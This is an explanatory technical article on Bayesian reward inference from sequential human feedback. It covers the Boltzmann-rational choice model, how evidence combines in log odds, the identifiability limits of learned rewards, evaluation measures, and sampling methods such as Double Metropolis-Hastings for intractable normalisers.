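# Bayesian inference of reward functions from sequential human feedback

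## What does it mean to infer a reward from successive feedback?

Bayesian reward inference lets a machine learn what a person wants by treating the person's behaviour as evidence. The machine starts with a set of candidate reward functions, each a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person might want it, and assigns each one a probability. Each time the person corrects the machine, compares two of its attempts, rates one or demonstrates the task, the machine shifts probability towards the candidates under which that response was likely. The method comes from robotics and from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act in ways that collect reward. Engineers use it because it is very hard to write a scoring rule that works in every situation.

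*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a robot carrying a full bag of groceries towards a table. The robot is heading for a wet patch, so a person pushes its arm aside. A moment later the person pushes again because the bag is about to hit a hat, and then a third time to stop the arm squashing the groceries. The person doesn't explain any of the pushes. The first could mean that they dislike the wet patch, want the bag on the left, or don't mind squashed groceries. The study ran this scene with two robot arms and real participants.

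### Trajectories, features and weights

The robot's path from start to finish is a trajectory, written ξ: the sequence of states it passes through. Features, written Φ(ξ), boil a trajectory down to a few numbers, such as its clearance from the wet patch and how hard it squeezes the bag. The weights θ record how much the person cares about each feature, and the reward is the weighted sum

R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ).

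Suppose path A has a clearance of 0.5 and a squeeze of 0.1, and path B has a clearance of 0.8 and a squeeze of 0.4. A person with weights (2, −3) scores A at 0.7 and B at 0.4, and so prefers A. A person with weights (2, −1), who minds squashed groceries less, scores A at 0.9 and B at 1.2, and so prefers B. The learner knows the features Φ and has to infer the weights θ.

The linear form is convenient, but some newer methods replace it with a neural network. Either way, the learner can only infer rewards that its model can represent. For example, if the person cares about noise but no feature measures it, no value of θ will give the right reward.

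A feedback event is a single observed human signal, such as a push, a comparison or a rating. Before the event, the learner has a prior, P(θ), over the possible weights. The likelihood is the probability that a person with weights θ would have given this feedback. The learner multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the result to sum to one. This gives the posterior, which becomes the prior for the next event.

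### The noisily rational person

The likelihood needs a model of how people behave, and nearly all of the field uses the same one. A person facing a set of options picks option c with probability

P(c | θ) = exp(β R(c; θ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ), the normaliser, is the sum of exp(β R) over all the options. Better options are exponentially more likely, and mistakes happen mostly between options of similar value. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0 the person with weights (2, −3) chooses between paths A and B by coin toss. At β = 1 that person picks A 57% of the time, and at β = 10, 95% of the time. As β goes to infinity the person never errs, and each choice becomes a hard constraint that eliminates every θ under which another option was better.

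Psychologists and economists used this formula long before roboticists did, and with two options it is the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) adds a justification based on maximum entropy. If we assume only that a person's choices fall short of the best option by some amount ε on average, the formula gives the probability distribution with the highest entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further assumptions. Each ε corresponds to a single value of β. This supports using the formula as a default, but it isn't evidence that people err in this way.

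Only the product of β and θ enters the formula, so a careful person with mild preferences makes the same choices as a careless person with strong ones. Researchers usually resolve this ambiguity by fixing either β or the length of θ in advance.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs in the exponent. Most work on comparing short clips of behaviour uses the reward collected during each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, using two clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not hit it yet; in the other, it escapes an imminent crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher reward, but hardly anyone would prefer it. They instead score each clip by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones, which predicted real people's preferences better in a grid-world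 delivery task.

Putting a prior over rewards and updating it on behaviour goes back to Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used an expert's recorded actions as evidence and assumed that the probability of an action rises exponentially with the long-run reward it leads to, with a coefficient α that corresponds to β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same application of Bayes' theorem and uses the posterior to decide where to ask for the next demonstration.

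### Every signal as a choice

Jeon and colleagues use one formula to interpret feedback as different as demonstrations, shoves and spoken orders. For each kind, they specify what else the person could have done and what robot behaviour each alternative stands for. They call this link between alternatives and behaviour the grounding. It is necessary because the reward function scores trajectories and can't directly score a shove or a sentence.

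| Feedback | Options open to the person | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Switching off | Press the button, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the full planned path |
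| Order in words | Every instruction the person might have given | Any path consistent with the instruction, all equally likely |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | The robot's path, or the path the person expected |

Even a bare command such as pressing the off switch carries information about reward, because the person could have left the robot alone. By pressing it, the person indicates that standing still here is better than whatever the robot was about to do. Orders are also chosen over alternatives. A robot that never moves complies with "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay put would have given that order instead. The formula accounts for this because its normaliser runs over the alternative instructions.

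Inferring a reward from a correction requires an assumption about what else the person could have done, and a wrong assumption skews the inference. Comparisons avoid this problem because the options are the ones the person was shown. Suppose a person can reach only one arm of a two-armed robot holding a bag, but the learner assumes they could have moved both. If their push happens to squeeze the bag, the learner will treat the squeeze as deliberate.

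Some kinds of feedback fit the scheme less neatly. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stops, using a separate likelihood for each. For ratings, it assumes that the person has a noisy sense of a trajectory's worth and reports which of several unevenly spaced bands it falls into. For stops, it replaces the single decision between "off" and "nothing" with a chance of intervention that grows at every step as the robot's mistakes accumulate. The same approach can use any signal whose probability given the reward can be written down.

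To combine several events, both papers multiply the likelihoods:

P(θ | c₁, …, c_K) ∝ P(θ) × P(c₁ | θ) × … × P(c_K | θ).

This step assumes conditional independence, meaning that once θ is fixed, one feedback event carries no information about another. Because a product is the same in any order, a learner that uses this rule would also draw the same conclusion if the three pushes arrived in reverse, as long as each kept its own circumstances. Treating feedback this way seems fine for separate comparisons of unrelated clips, but it is doubtful when a person pushes a third time to repair a side effect of the first push.

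### Why several rewards fit the same feedback

Some ambiguity comes from a lack of data, and another question can resolve it. For example, if the learner asks a person to compare two paths that both end at the table, the answer cannot reveal how much the person cares about reaching the table.

Other ambiguity remains however much data of a given type is available. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) catalogues this ambiguity for the common types of feedback. If two reward functions lead an expert to behave identically, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. One way to build such a pair is to take a reward function and add a bonus for entering a state, then subtract that bonus, adjusted for discounting, on leaving.

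Knox and colleagues give a case with worse consequences. In a simple maze, a robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. If the model scores clips by summed reward, adding 2 to the reward for every step raises the scores of any two clips of equal length by the same amount. The difference between their scores doesn't change, so neither does the probability of each answer. But the best behaviour does change. Each step now gives a reward of 1, so a robot that maximises the second reward avoids the goal and keeps moving for as long as it can.

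As another example, suppose a safe action yields 0 and a risky one yields either a prize or a loss of 10, with equal chances. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. A person who compares outcomes and never makes mistakes ranks prize above safe above loss in both cases, so the learner cannot tell them apart. A noisy person's answers are more informative. Under the exponential model, the learner can infer the size of the gap between two options from how often the person makes mistakes, whereas perfect answers reveal only the order. Skalse and colleagues prove this, but note that it depends heavily on the exact shape of the noise and on unlimited data, so a learner with twenty answers from a real person should not count on it.

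The leftover ambiguity is often harmless, because all the remaining candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes two ways rewards can be equivalent. They can have the same best policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions), or they can rank all policies in the same order. The second standard is stricter, and safer for a robot that may never find the best policy.

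Moving to a new environment can break either kind of equivalence. Skalse and colleagues prove that when reward may depend on where an action leads, two reward functions can have identical consequences in the training environment but differ by any amount in the new one wherever actions have different effects there. This is a risk when a reward learned in simulation is used on a physical robot. One remedy is to combine sources of feedback that have different ambiguities, or to gather feedback in several environments.

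### Two things called discounting

In reinforcement learning, the discount factor, γ, reduces the weight of future rewards when scoring a single trajectory, so a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The forgetting factor, λ, reduces the weight the learner gives to past feedback, multiplying it by λ each time a new event arrives. If both factors are 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a push from ten events ago counts for about 35% of a new one. A learner can use either factor without the other. Ramachandran and Amir, for example, discount future reward but give every observation full weight.

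The notation is easy to confuse. Li and colleagues use α for the factor that reduces the weight of earlier corrections, and γ for both the discount on future reward and the penalty on the person's effort. Baur and colleagues use ρ for the factor that reduces the weight of the robot's older mistakes in the period before a single stop. ρ describes how long a clumsy movement affects the person's judgment, not how long the stop affects the learner's estimate of the reward.

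### How to tell whether the inference is right

Experimenters know the true weights if they simulated the person or, like Li and colleagues, assigned each participant a reward from a short list. With a short list, two natural scores are the probability the posterior puts on the true reward and whether the true reward is the top hypothesis. A learner can do well on the second score and poorly on the first. For example, a learner that puts 34% on the true reward and 33% on each of two rivals has the right top hypothesis but almost no grounds for acting on it.

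When θ varies continuously, researchers measure parameter error as either the straight-line distance between the learned and true weights or the cosine of the angle between them. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) uses the cosine, which equals 1 when the two weight vectors point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Regret measures how much less reward the learner's chosen behaviour earns than the best behaviour, under the true weights. Researchers can also check how much probability the learner gave to choices it had not yet seen.

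These measures can rank the same two learners differently. Return to the person with weights (2, −3), who prefers path A, and set β = 10:

| Learned weights | Distance from truth | Cosine | Regret | Predicted chance that the person picks A (true value 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, −6) | 3.6 | 1.00 | 0 | 99.8% |
| (2, −1) | 2.0 | 0.87 | 0.3 | 5% |

The second learner's estimate is closer in distance to the true reward, but it sends the robot down the wrong path. The first learner makes the right decision every time, although its predictions of what the person will say are overconfident.

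Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) conclude in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* that a learner that chooses questions to determine every weight wastes some of them on differences that never affect behaviour. They instead choose questions to improve whichever measure matters for the task, and report gains of up to 85% in learning rewards that carry over to new settings. One measure they try is the EPIC distance, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), which compares two reward functions directly, assigns zero distance to equivalent ones and bounds regret.

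A lower EPIC distance doesn't guarantee a better policy. In one of Baur and colleagues' grid worlds, the mix of feedback with the lowest EPIC distance (0.380) produced a policy that scored 82, where 100 is roughly optimal. Using all four types of feedback gave a distance of 0.383 and a score of 100. The mismatch can be larger with language models. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) tested how well a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers predicts the quality of the language model trained on it. The correlation was negative when accuracy was measured on a public benchmark, RewardBench2, instead of on prompts like those used in training.

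Of the five measures, regret is the closest to what people want from a robot, but it also reflects planning failures unrelated to the inference. For that reason, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) scores its learners on held-out choices instead. Held-out choices are also the only one of the five measures that doesn't require knowing a person's true θ, which nobody can look up outside the laboratory.

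## How does one piece of feedback change the belief?

Each update multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales, and the result serves as the prior for the next event. Write bₖ(θ) for the belief after k events, cₖ for the k-th event, and Qₖ for the circumstances in which it occurred, such as the two paths on show. The update is

bₖ(θ) = P(cₖ | Qₖ, θ) × bₖ₋₁(θ) / Nₖ.

Here b₀ is the prior, and Nₖ is the sum of the numerator over all candidate reward functions, so it is the same for every θ. Nₖ is easy to confuse with the normaliser Z(θ) inside the likelihood, which sums over the feedback the person could have given and varies with θ.

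### One event at a time, or all at once

A learner that updates after every event reaches the same belief as one that stores all the feedback and processes it in a single batch. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, use both forms interchangeably, and the proof takes two lines. Replace bₖ₋₁ in the update by its own formula, then do the same for bₖ₋₂, and so on back to the prior. After K events this gives

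b_K(θ) = b₀(θ) × P(c₁ | Q₁, θ) × … × P(c_K | Q_K, θ) / (N₁ × … × N_K).

The numerator is the prior times the product of the likelihoods, as in the batch formula. The denominator doesn't contain θ, and the sequential and batch posteriors both sum to one, so they are equal. Since the likelihoods are multiplied together, the order of the events doesn't affect the posterior.

The proof assumes conditional independence when it writes each factor as P(cₖ | Qₖ, θ), without conditioning on earlier feedback. It also assumes that θ stays the same throughout. Later sections cover what happens when either assumption fails.

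The result still holds if the learner chooses its next question based on earlier answers. The probability of the whole history then includes a factor for the probability that the learner asked Qₖ. This factor depends only on what the learner has already seen, not on θ, so it is the same for every candidate and cancels.

### Evidence adds up in log odds

With two candidates, A and B, it is simpler to track the ratio of their probabilities. Nₖ cancels from the ratio, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

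log [bₖ(A) / bₖ(B)] = log [bₖ₋₁(A) / bₖ₋₁(B)] + log [P(cₖ | Qₖ, A) / P(cₖ | Qₖ, B)].

The new log odds are the old log odds plus a term that depends only on the new event.

Suppose the grocery-carrying robot is considering two hypotheses about its owner. If the owner is careful, a slow path is worth one unit of reward more than a fast one. If the owner is hurried, the slow path is worth one unit less. The robot starts with equal priors, assumes β = 1, and asks the owner to choose between a slow path and a fast one. A careful owner picks the slow path with probability e / (e + 1) = 0.731, and a hurried owner picks it with probability 0.269. The ratio of these probabilities is e, and its natural logarithm is 1. So each "slow" answer adds 1 to the log odds in favour of "careful", and each "fast" answer subtracts 1.

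| Answers so far | Log odds | Probability that the owner is careful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% |
| Slow | 1 | 73% |
| Slow, slow | 2 | 88% |
| Slow, slow, slow | 3 | 95% |
| Slow, slow, slow, fast | 2 | 88% |

Each agreeing answer is equally strong evidence, but the probability rises by 23 points, then 15, then 7, because there is less doubt left to remove. The contradicting answer lowers the probability by exactly as much as the third answer raised it. The robot can still believe the owner is careful, because a careful owner with β = 1 picks the fast path 27% of the time.

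The prior sets the starting log odds. If the robot had initially given "careful" a 10% chance, its log odds would have started at −2.2, and three agreeing answers would have raised the probability to only 69%. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever feedback the owner gives.

In this example, the posterior depends only on how many more slow answers than fast ones there are. Two slow answers and no fast ones give a posterior of 88%, and so do 51 slow answers and 49 fast ones. But under either hypothesis, 100 answers should split roughly 73 to 27. A 51 to 49 split is about five standard deviations away from that, so something in the model is probably wrong. The posterior doesn't show this because it only compares the candidates with each other. To detect the problem, the learner would also have to check how well its leading candidate predicts the answers.

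### Why some events teach more than others

How far an answer moves the belief depends on how much its probability differs between the hypotheses. Under the weights (2, −3) and (2, −1), the rewards of the earlier paths A and B differ by 0.3 in opposite directions. In symmetrical cases like this one, an answer shifts the log odds by β times the difference in reward. At β = 10, one answer about A and B shifts the log odds by 3, as much as the three slow answers above. At β = 1, the same shift would take ten agreeing answers.

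If an event is equally likely under every hypothesis, the likelihood ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the belief doesn't change. This happens when the learner asks its owner to choose between two copies of the same path. Volume removal, a popular method for picking questions, can recommend such a question because it favors questions whose answers are hardest for the learner to predict. Bıyık and colleagues prove that showing identical options is one of the optimal solutions to the method's objective. They also describe a less extreme case, in which a car is learning how fast its owner likes to merge and its belief is uniform from 20 to 30 mph. Asking the owner to choose between 24.9 and 25.1 mph splits the range in half, but the owner can't tell the two speeds apart.

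Their alternative is to maximise information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew θ:

gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer | θ),

where H is entropy, measured in bits. Before the robot's first question, the two answers are equally likely, so H(answer) is 1 bit. But even a robot that knew its owner to be careful would face 0.84 bits of uncertainty, because the owner is so noisy. The question is therefore worth only 0.16 bits. With β = 10 it would be worth almost a full bit, the most that any choice between two options can provide. With identical paths the two terms are equal and the gain is zero.

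Unprompted feedback can be uninformative too. In *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, Losey and O'Malley (2018) simulate a robot that doesn't know whether its user minds it carrying coffee near a laptop. If the laptop is far from the robot's path, a small push can't change how close the coffee comes to it, so the push doesn't help the robot learn whether the user minds.

Demonstrations usually rule out more reward functions than comparisons do. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world containing a rug. A comparison between a path over the rug and a path around it eliminates the rewards that favour walking on the rug. A demonstration also eliminates those that penalise reaching the goal and those that favour getting the rug dirty, because the person could have shown a path that missed the goal or dirtied the rug. When they let the learner choose which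 type of feedback to request, it did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a learner that collects demonstrations before choosing its comparisons gains at least as much information as one that does the reverse. This is consistent with the result about shuffling, because reordering a fixed set of events doesn't change the belief, whereas a learner that has seen the demonstrations can choose better comparisons.

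### Combining different types of feedback

Each type of feedback has its own likelihood, so log odds add across types just as they do across repeated comparisons. Jeon and colleagues give each type its own β, since a person may be more precise when comparing two videos than when pushing a robot arm.

The owner from the earlier example, who may be careful or hurried, has picked the slow path once. Next, the owner presses the off switch while the robot is moving. We assume that standing still is worth 1 more than carrying on if the owner is careful and 0.5 less if they are hurried, and that β = 2 for this kind of decision. Finally, the owner gives another path the middle of three ratings. We assume that this path is worth 1 to a careful owner and 0 to a hurried one, and that the owner gives the middle rating when the path's value, after some noise in their judgment, falls between −1 and 1.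 The noise follows the rating model of Baur and colleagues.

| Event | Probability if careful | Probability if hurried | Shift in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the slow path | 0.731 | 0.269 | +1.00 |
| Presses the off switch | 0.881 | 0.269 | +1.19 |
| Gives the middle rating | 0.381 | 0.462 | −0.19 |

The total is 2.00, so the robot ends up 88% sure that the owner is careful. The middle rating is weak evidence for "hurried", even though it looks neutral, because a careful owner would have been more likely to give the top rating.

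Baur and colleagues contrast this approach with methods that add up a separate training loss for each type of feedback, using weights an engineer chooses. In a posterior, the likelihoods determine the weights. That is an improvement, but it only partly solves the problem, because somebody still has to set or estimate each β and the boundaries between ratings. If β is too high for demonstrations, they will outweigh all the other feedback.

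The table also omits the evidence from the owner's choice of feedback type. The owner pressed the off switch when they could have corrected the robot's path, which suggests that no small correction would have been good enough. Jeon and colleagues propose treating this choice as a separate feedback event with its own likelihood.

### When the learner doesn't know the person's criterion

A high score tells the learner that an option is good but not why. Liang and Kawaguchi (2026), in *Bayesian Test-Time Inference of Task-Aligned Similarity from Weak Interactive Feedback*, deal with this by inferring the reason as well. Their method, BASIS, helps language-model systems choose among candidates, such as draft replies or worked examples to put in a prompt. It assumes that there is an unknown best candidate z and an unknown criterion a, such as topic, structure or tone, from a list that the designer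 supplies. The pair (z, a) takes the place of θ, and the update has the familiar form:

pₜ(z, a) ∝ p(yₜ | qₜ, z, a) × pₜ₋₁(z, a),

where qₜ is the candidate or pair of candidates that the system presents and yₜ is the feedback. Scores have a normal distribution around the value that the pair predicts, comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model, and pass-or-fail verdicts follow a logistic curve. For scores, the evidence grows with the square of the disagreement. If two pairs predict scores that are twice as far apart, the average shift in log odds towards the true pair is four times as large.

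BASIS keeps a probability for every pair of candidate and criterion. Summing over the candidates gives the probability of each criterion, but the sums don't show which criterion goes with which candidate. Suppose the feedback so far fits only two explanations, equally well: the person wants draft 1 and cares about topic, or they want draft 2 and care about tone. Each draft and each criterion then has a probability of 50%. A learner that stored only those four numbers and treated them as independent would give a 25% chance to "draft 1, for its tone", which the feedback has ruled out.

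Liang and Kawaguchi first tested BASIS on a guessing task with 50 candidate concepts, five possible criteria and simulated feedback. After six questions, BASIS had found the right concept 68.1% of the time, compared with 56.0% for a fixed, pre-tuned blend of the criteria and 51.9% for a Bayesian learner that inferred only the concept. A system that was told the criterion reached 79.5%.

On more realistic tasks, the advantage was small. When choosing among draft replies, BASIS had a win rate of 63.8%, compared with 61.4% for the tuned blend. When choosing worked examples for reasoning problems, it raised accuracy from 72.3% to 73.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from adapting the weights on the criteria. Keeping the full table of pairs, rather than treating candidate and criterion as independent, added less than a point.

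In one case, the probability that empathy was the relevant criterion rose from 0.17 to 0.55. In another, the relevant criterion was humour, which wasn't on the list, and BASIS favoured formality instead. In a logic puzzle about the order of five birds, the feedback favoured an example that resembled the puzzle on the surface but didn't involve the same reasoning. BASIS followed the feedback and the model got the answer wrong, while it answered correctly with the tuned blend. Most of the feedback in these experiments came from automatic checkers and scoring rubrics, so the experiments don't establish how well the method would work with live users.

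### Acting on the belief

Eventually the learner has to do something. If the reward is linear in θ and the learner is making a single decision, with no chance to learn more before its consequences arrive, it should act as though the average of its belief were the truth. The expected reward of a path ξ is

E[θ · Φ(ξ)] = E[θ] · Φ(ξ),

because Φ(ξ) is known and can come outside the average. The path with the highest expected reward is therefore the best path for the posterior mean, E[θ].

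Acting on the single most probable reward can lead to a different choice. Suppose the robot assigns a 60% chance to the weights (2, −1) and a 40% chance to the weights (2, −6), which penalize squashing the groceries much more heavily. It must choose between path A, with features (0.5, 0.1), and path B, with features (0.8, 0.4).

| Path | Reward under (2, −1) | Reward under (2, −6) | Expected reward | Expected regret |
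|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| B | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The most probable weights favour B, but the mean weights, (2, −3), favour A, which has the lower expected regret. The mean is a summary that leads to the right decision. It isn't the robot's best guess about what the person wants, since the robot gives (2, −3) zero probability. The mean depends on the candidates sharing a meaningful scale, because a candidate with very large weights can dominate the average.

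Ramachandran and Amir prove the same result for policies that run over many steps. The long-run value of a fixed policy is a linear function of the rewards, so the best policy for the mean reward minimises the expected loss. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) builds on this result. If some policy has zero expected regret in each available environment, the mean reward produces optimal behaviour in all of them, so remaining uncertainty about θ causes no regret there.

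In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2011) argue for using the most probable reward rather than the posterior mean. In their example, a chain of five states has a small reward at the left end and a large one at the right, and an expert always chooses the action that tends to move right. In the leftmost state, a learner using the posterior mean chooses the other action, which returns it to the left end, while a learner using the most probable reward copies the expert. Choi and Kim attribute this error to averaging over many rewards that are inconsistent with the expert's behaviour.

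The example is consistent with the theorem because the mean is best on average over the belief, while the example tests it against one particular true reward. Rewards inconsistent with the expert's behaviour have nonzero probability only because the likelihood allows for expert mistakes. If the learner assumed the expert never made mistakes, it would exclude these rewards. The remaining rewards would form a convex set, so their average would also fit the expert's behaviour.

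Choi and Kim's experiments support their case for using the most probable reward. In grid worlds where both methods used the correct Gaussian prior, the most probable reward lost less value than the mean in all four settings where they could compute both. They could only estimate the mean by sampling, however, so the sampler may account for some of the gap. Ramachandran and Amir argue against using the most probable reward because, when a belief has several separate peaks, the highest one may represent it poorly.

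Another drawback of planning with the mean is that it ignores how uncertain the learner is. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses the mean anyway, for simplicity. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) instead looks for paths that do well even under the worst plausible reward. If the robot puts 90% probability on (2, −1) and 10% on (2, −6), planning with the mean picks B, which has an expected reward of 1.0 against 0.85 for A, while a cautious planner picks A to avoid the 10% chance of getting −0.8. Caution makes sense when a bad outcome would be hard to reverse, but it lowers the average reward, and its choices can change with the way the designer encodes the features.

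A learner that keeps only its best guess also learns less from the next event. In Losey and O'Malley's example, a user pushes the coffee away from a laptop near a table, and the robot concludes that it should avoid both. It has good reason to avoid the laptop, but the user may not mind it crossing the table. The standard method at the time stored one estimate of θ and moved it by a fixed step after each correction, so it did not record which conclusion was uncertain.

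Losey and O'Malley replace this with a Kalman filter, which tracks a mean and a measure of uncertainty for the weights. The uncertainty sets the size of each step. In a simplified version with one weight and a noise variance of 0.1, a correction moves a weight with variance 1 about 91% of the way to the value the correction implies, but one with variance 0.01 only about 9%. In their simulations, the robot with the filter had lower error and regret than the one with fixed steps, even though the simulated user's corrections were biased in a way the filter didn't model. A third robot used its uncertainty to choose where to be corrected, from 48 arrangements of the laptop, the table and its own starting point. Its advantage was greatest when it began with a good estimate of one weight and a poor estimate of the other.

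## How is the belief computed when rewards and behaviours are continuous?

With two candidate rewards and a few possible answers, an update takes a handful of multiplications. But a robot arm can follow infinitely many paths, and its owner's weights can take any value. After one demonstration ξ, the posterior is

P(θ | ξ) = exp(β R(ξ; θ)) × P(θ) / (Z(θ) × P(ξ)),

and both terms in the denominator are now integrals. P(ξ) is an integral over all the rewards the person could have in mind. Z(θ) is an integral of exp(β R) over all the trajectories they could have shown, and it has a different value for each θ. Statisticians call such a posterior doubly intractable. Haran, Kang and Park (2026), in *Algorithms for Models with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, illustrate the scale with 300 particles that can each be in one of two states. Even there, Z(θ) is a sum of more than 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms.

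Comparisons escape the second difficulty, because their normaliser has only two terms. Demonstrations and corrections do not.

### A grid of candidate rewards

The simplest approach is to replace the continuous space of rewards with a finite list. The learner can then update each candidate's probability directly, as Liang and Kawaguchi do with their candidate-criterion pairs. This works well for two or three weights, but the list grows exponentially with the number of weights. With 20 values per weight, two weights need 400 candidates and six need 64 million.

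A random sample of rewards can replace a regular grid. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) shows that reweighting a finite ensemble of reward models is equivalent, on average over possible ensembles, to updating a belief over the continuous space the models were drawn from. But any single ensemble can miss the region that contains the true reward.

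A grid only deals with the integral over rewards. The learner still needs Z(θ) for every candidate.

### Three shortcuts for the normaliser

Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, sort earlier robotics methods into three groups: those that ignore Z(θ), those that estimate it by sampling, and those that replace it with its largest term. They compare the three using a robot that is learning how to hold a cup. The person demonstrates one angle s, from 0 (horizontal) to π/2 (vertical), and the robot considers two rewards:

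- The person wants the cup horizontal, and the reward is −5(s + 1).
- The person wants the cup vertical, and the reward is s − π/2.

Rewards under the first hypothesis run from −5 down to −12.9, and under the second from 0 down to −1.6. A perfectly horizontal demonstration therefore has a higher raw score under "vertical" (−1.6) than under "horizontal" (−5). Z(θ) corrects for this by comparing each score with the scores of the alternatives. In this small example the integrals have exact solutions, so we can see what each shortcut does to the robot's belief after a horizontal demonstration, starting from equal priors:

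| Treatment of Z(θ) | Belief in "horizontal" at β = 1 | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 95% | 99.99% |
| Ignored | 3% | About 1 in 28 million |
| Replaced by the maximum | 83% | 99.96% |

Ignoring Z(θ) is sound only if Z(θ) is the same for every θ. For linear rewards with a weight vector of length one, Hoegerman and Losey prove that this holds when the features of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. A solid ball with trajectories spread evenly in every direction would also work, although they say that only a sphere does. Ordinary features lack this symmetry. For example, a robot arm that stays low and level may have features near zero, while one that rises and tilts may have features near one.

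An error in the normaliser is repeated with every demonstration, so more data doesn't fix it: the likelihood of K independent demonstrations contains Z(θ) to the power K. At β = 1, each horizontal demonstration should add 2.9 to the log odds in favour of "horizontal", but a robot that ignores Z(θ) subtracts 3.4.

The sampling method draws N trajectories uniformly at random and averages exp(β R) over them. This estimates Z(θ) divided by the volume of the trajectory space, and the volume cancels because it is the same for every θ. The method is sound for large N if the robot knows which trajectories are possible. It works poorly when β is high, because a few excellent trajectories then make up nearly all of the integral. In the cup example at β = 5, exp(β R) under "horizontal" falls to 37% of its peak within 0.04 radians, and there is a 77% chance that ten random angles all miss that strip.

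The maximum method uses the score of the single best trajectory. Hoegerman and Losey argue that its error vanishes as β goes to infinity, and in their tests with ten samples it did better than sampling at high β and worse at low β. Their proof represents the alternatives by a finite set of trajectories, so it leaves out the width of the peak around the best one. Near-optimal angles span a range about five times wider under "vertical" than under "horizontal", however large β becomes. This factor of five usually stops mattering at high β, because the rest of the evidence grows with β. The exception is a demonstration at 15 degrees, an angle that a reliable person who wanted either orientation would almost never show. There the maximum method gives 50% at any β, while the exact answer approaches 83% as β grows.

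### How Double Metropolis-Hastings cancels Z(θ)

Metropolis-Hastings sampling replaces the grid with a random walk through the space of rewards. At each step, the learner proposes a new θ′ near the current θ and divides the posterior probability of θ′ by that of θ. It moves to θ′ if the ratio is above 1, and otherwise moves with probability equal to the ratio. Over a long run, the share of time the walk spends in any region approaches that region's posterior probability. P(ξ) cancels from the ratio, but Z(θ) / Z(θ′) remains. The learner can approximate it with any of the three shortcuts, which introduces that shortcut's error.

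The exchange algorithm, which *MCMC for doubly-intractable distributions* (2012) sets out, removes it with simulated data. For one demonstration ξ, a step goes as follows:

1. Propose new weights θ′.
2. Simulate a trajectory ξ′ that a person with weights θ′ might have shown.
3. Multiply the usual ratio by P(ξ′ | θ) / P(ξ′ | θ′), and use the result to decide whether to move.

The real demonstration contributes Z(θ) / Z(θ′) and the simulated one contributes Z(θ′) / Z(θ), so both normalisers cancel. With equal priors, this leaves

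exp(β [R(ξ; θ′) − R(ξ′; θ′)] − β [R(ξ; θ) − R(ξ′; θ)]).

Each bracket measures how much better the real demonstration is than the simulated one, so it no longer matters that one reward function gives lower scores overall.

In the cup example with β = 1 and a horizontal demonstration, if the walk is at "vertical" and proposes "horizontal", the ratio is always at least 1, so the walk always moves. In the other direction, if the simulated person shows an angle of 1.2 radians, the ratio is e^(−7.2), or 0.0007, so the walk nearly always stays. Averaged over simulated angles, it moves back about 5% of the time, so it spends 95% of its steps at "horizontal". This matches the exact posterior, even though the learner never computed Z(θ).

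Step 2 requires an exact draw from the human model, which is rarely feasible. Double Metropolis-Hastings approximates this draw with a second, inner random walk. The inner walk starts from one of the person's demonstrations, perturbs it repeatedly, and accepts changes according to how much they raise the reward under θ′. Since θ′ stays fixed during this walk, its normaliser cancels too.

Double Metropolis-Hastings loses the exchange algorithm's guarantee. Haran and colleagues explain that its theory requires the inner and outer walks to grow long together, and that standard convergence checks don't detect errors from an inner walk that is too short. They recommend a diagnostic based on a relationship between slope and curvature that must hold for samples from the true posterior. For a simulated 30 × 30 image in four colours, the diagnostic indicated that at least 100 inner updates were needed.

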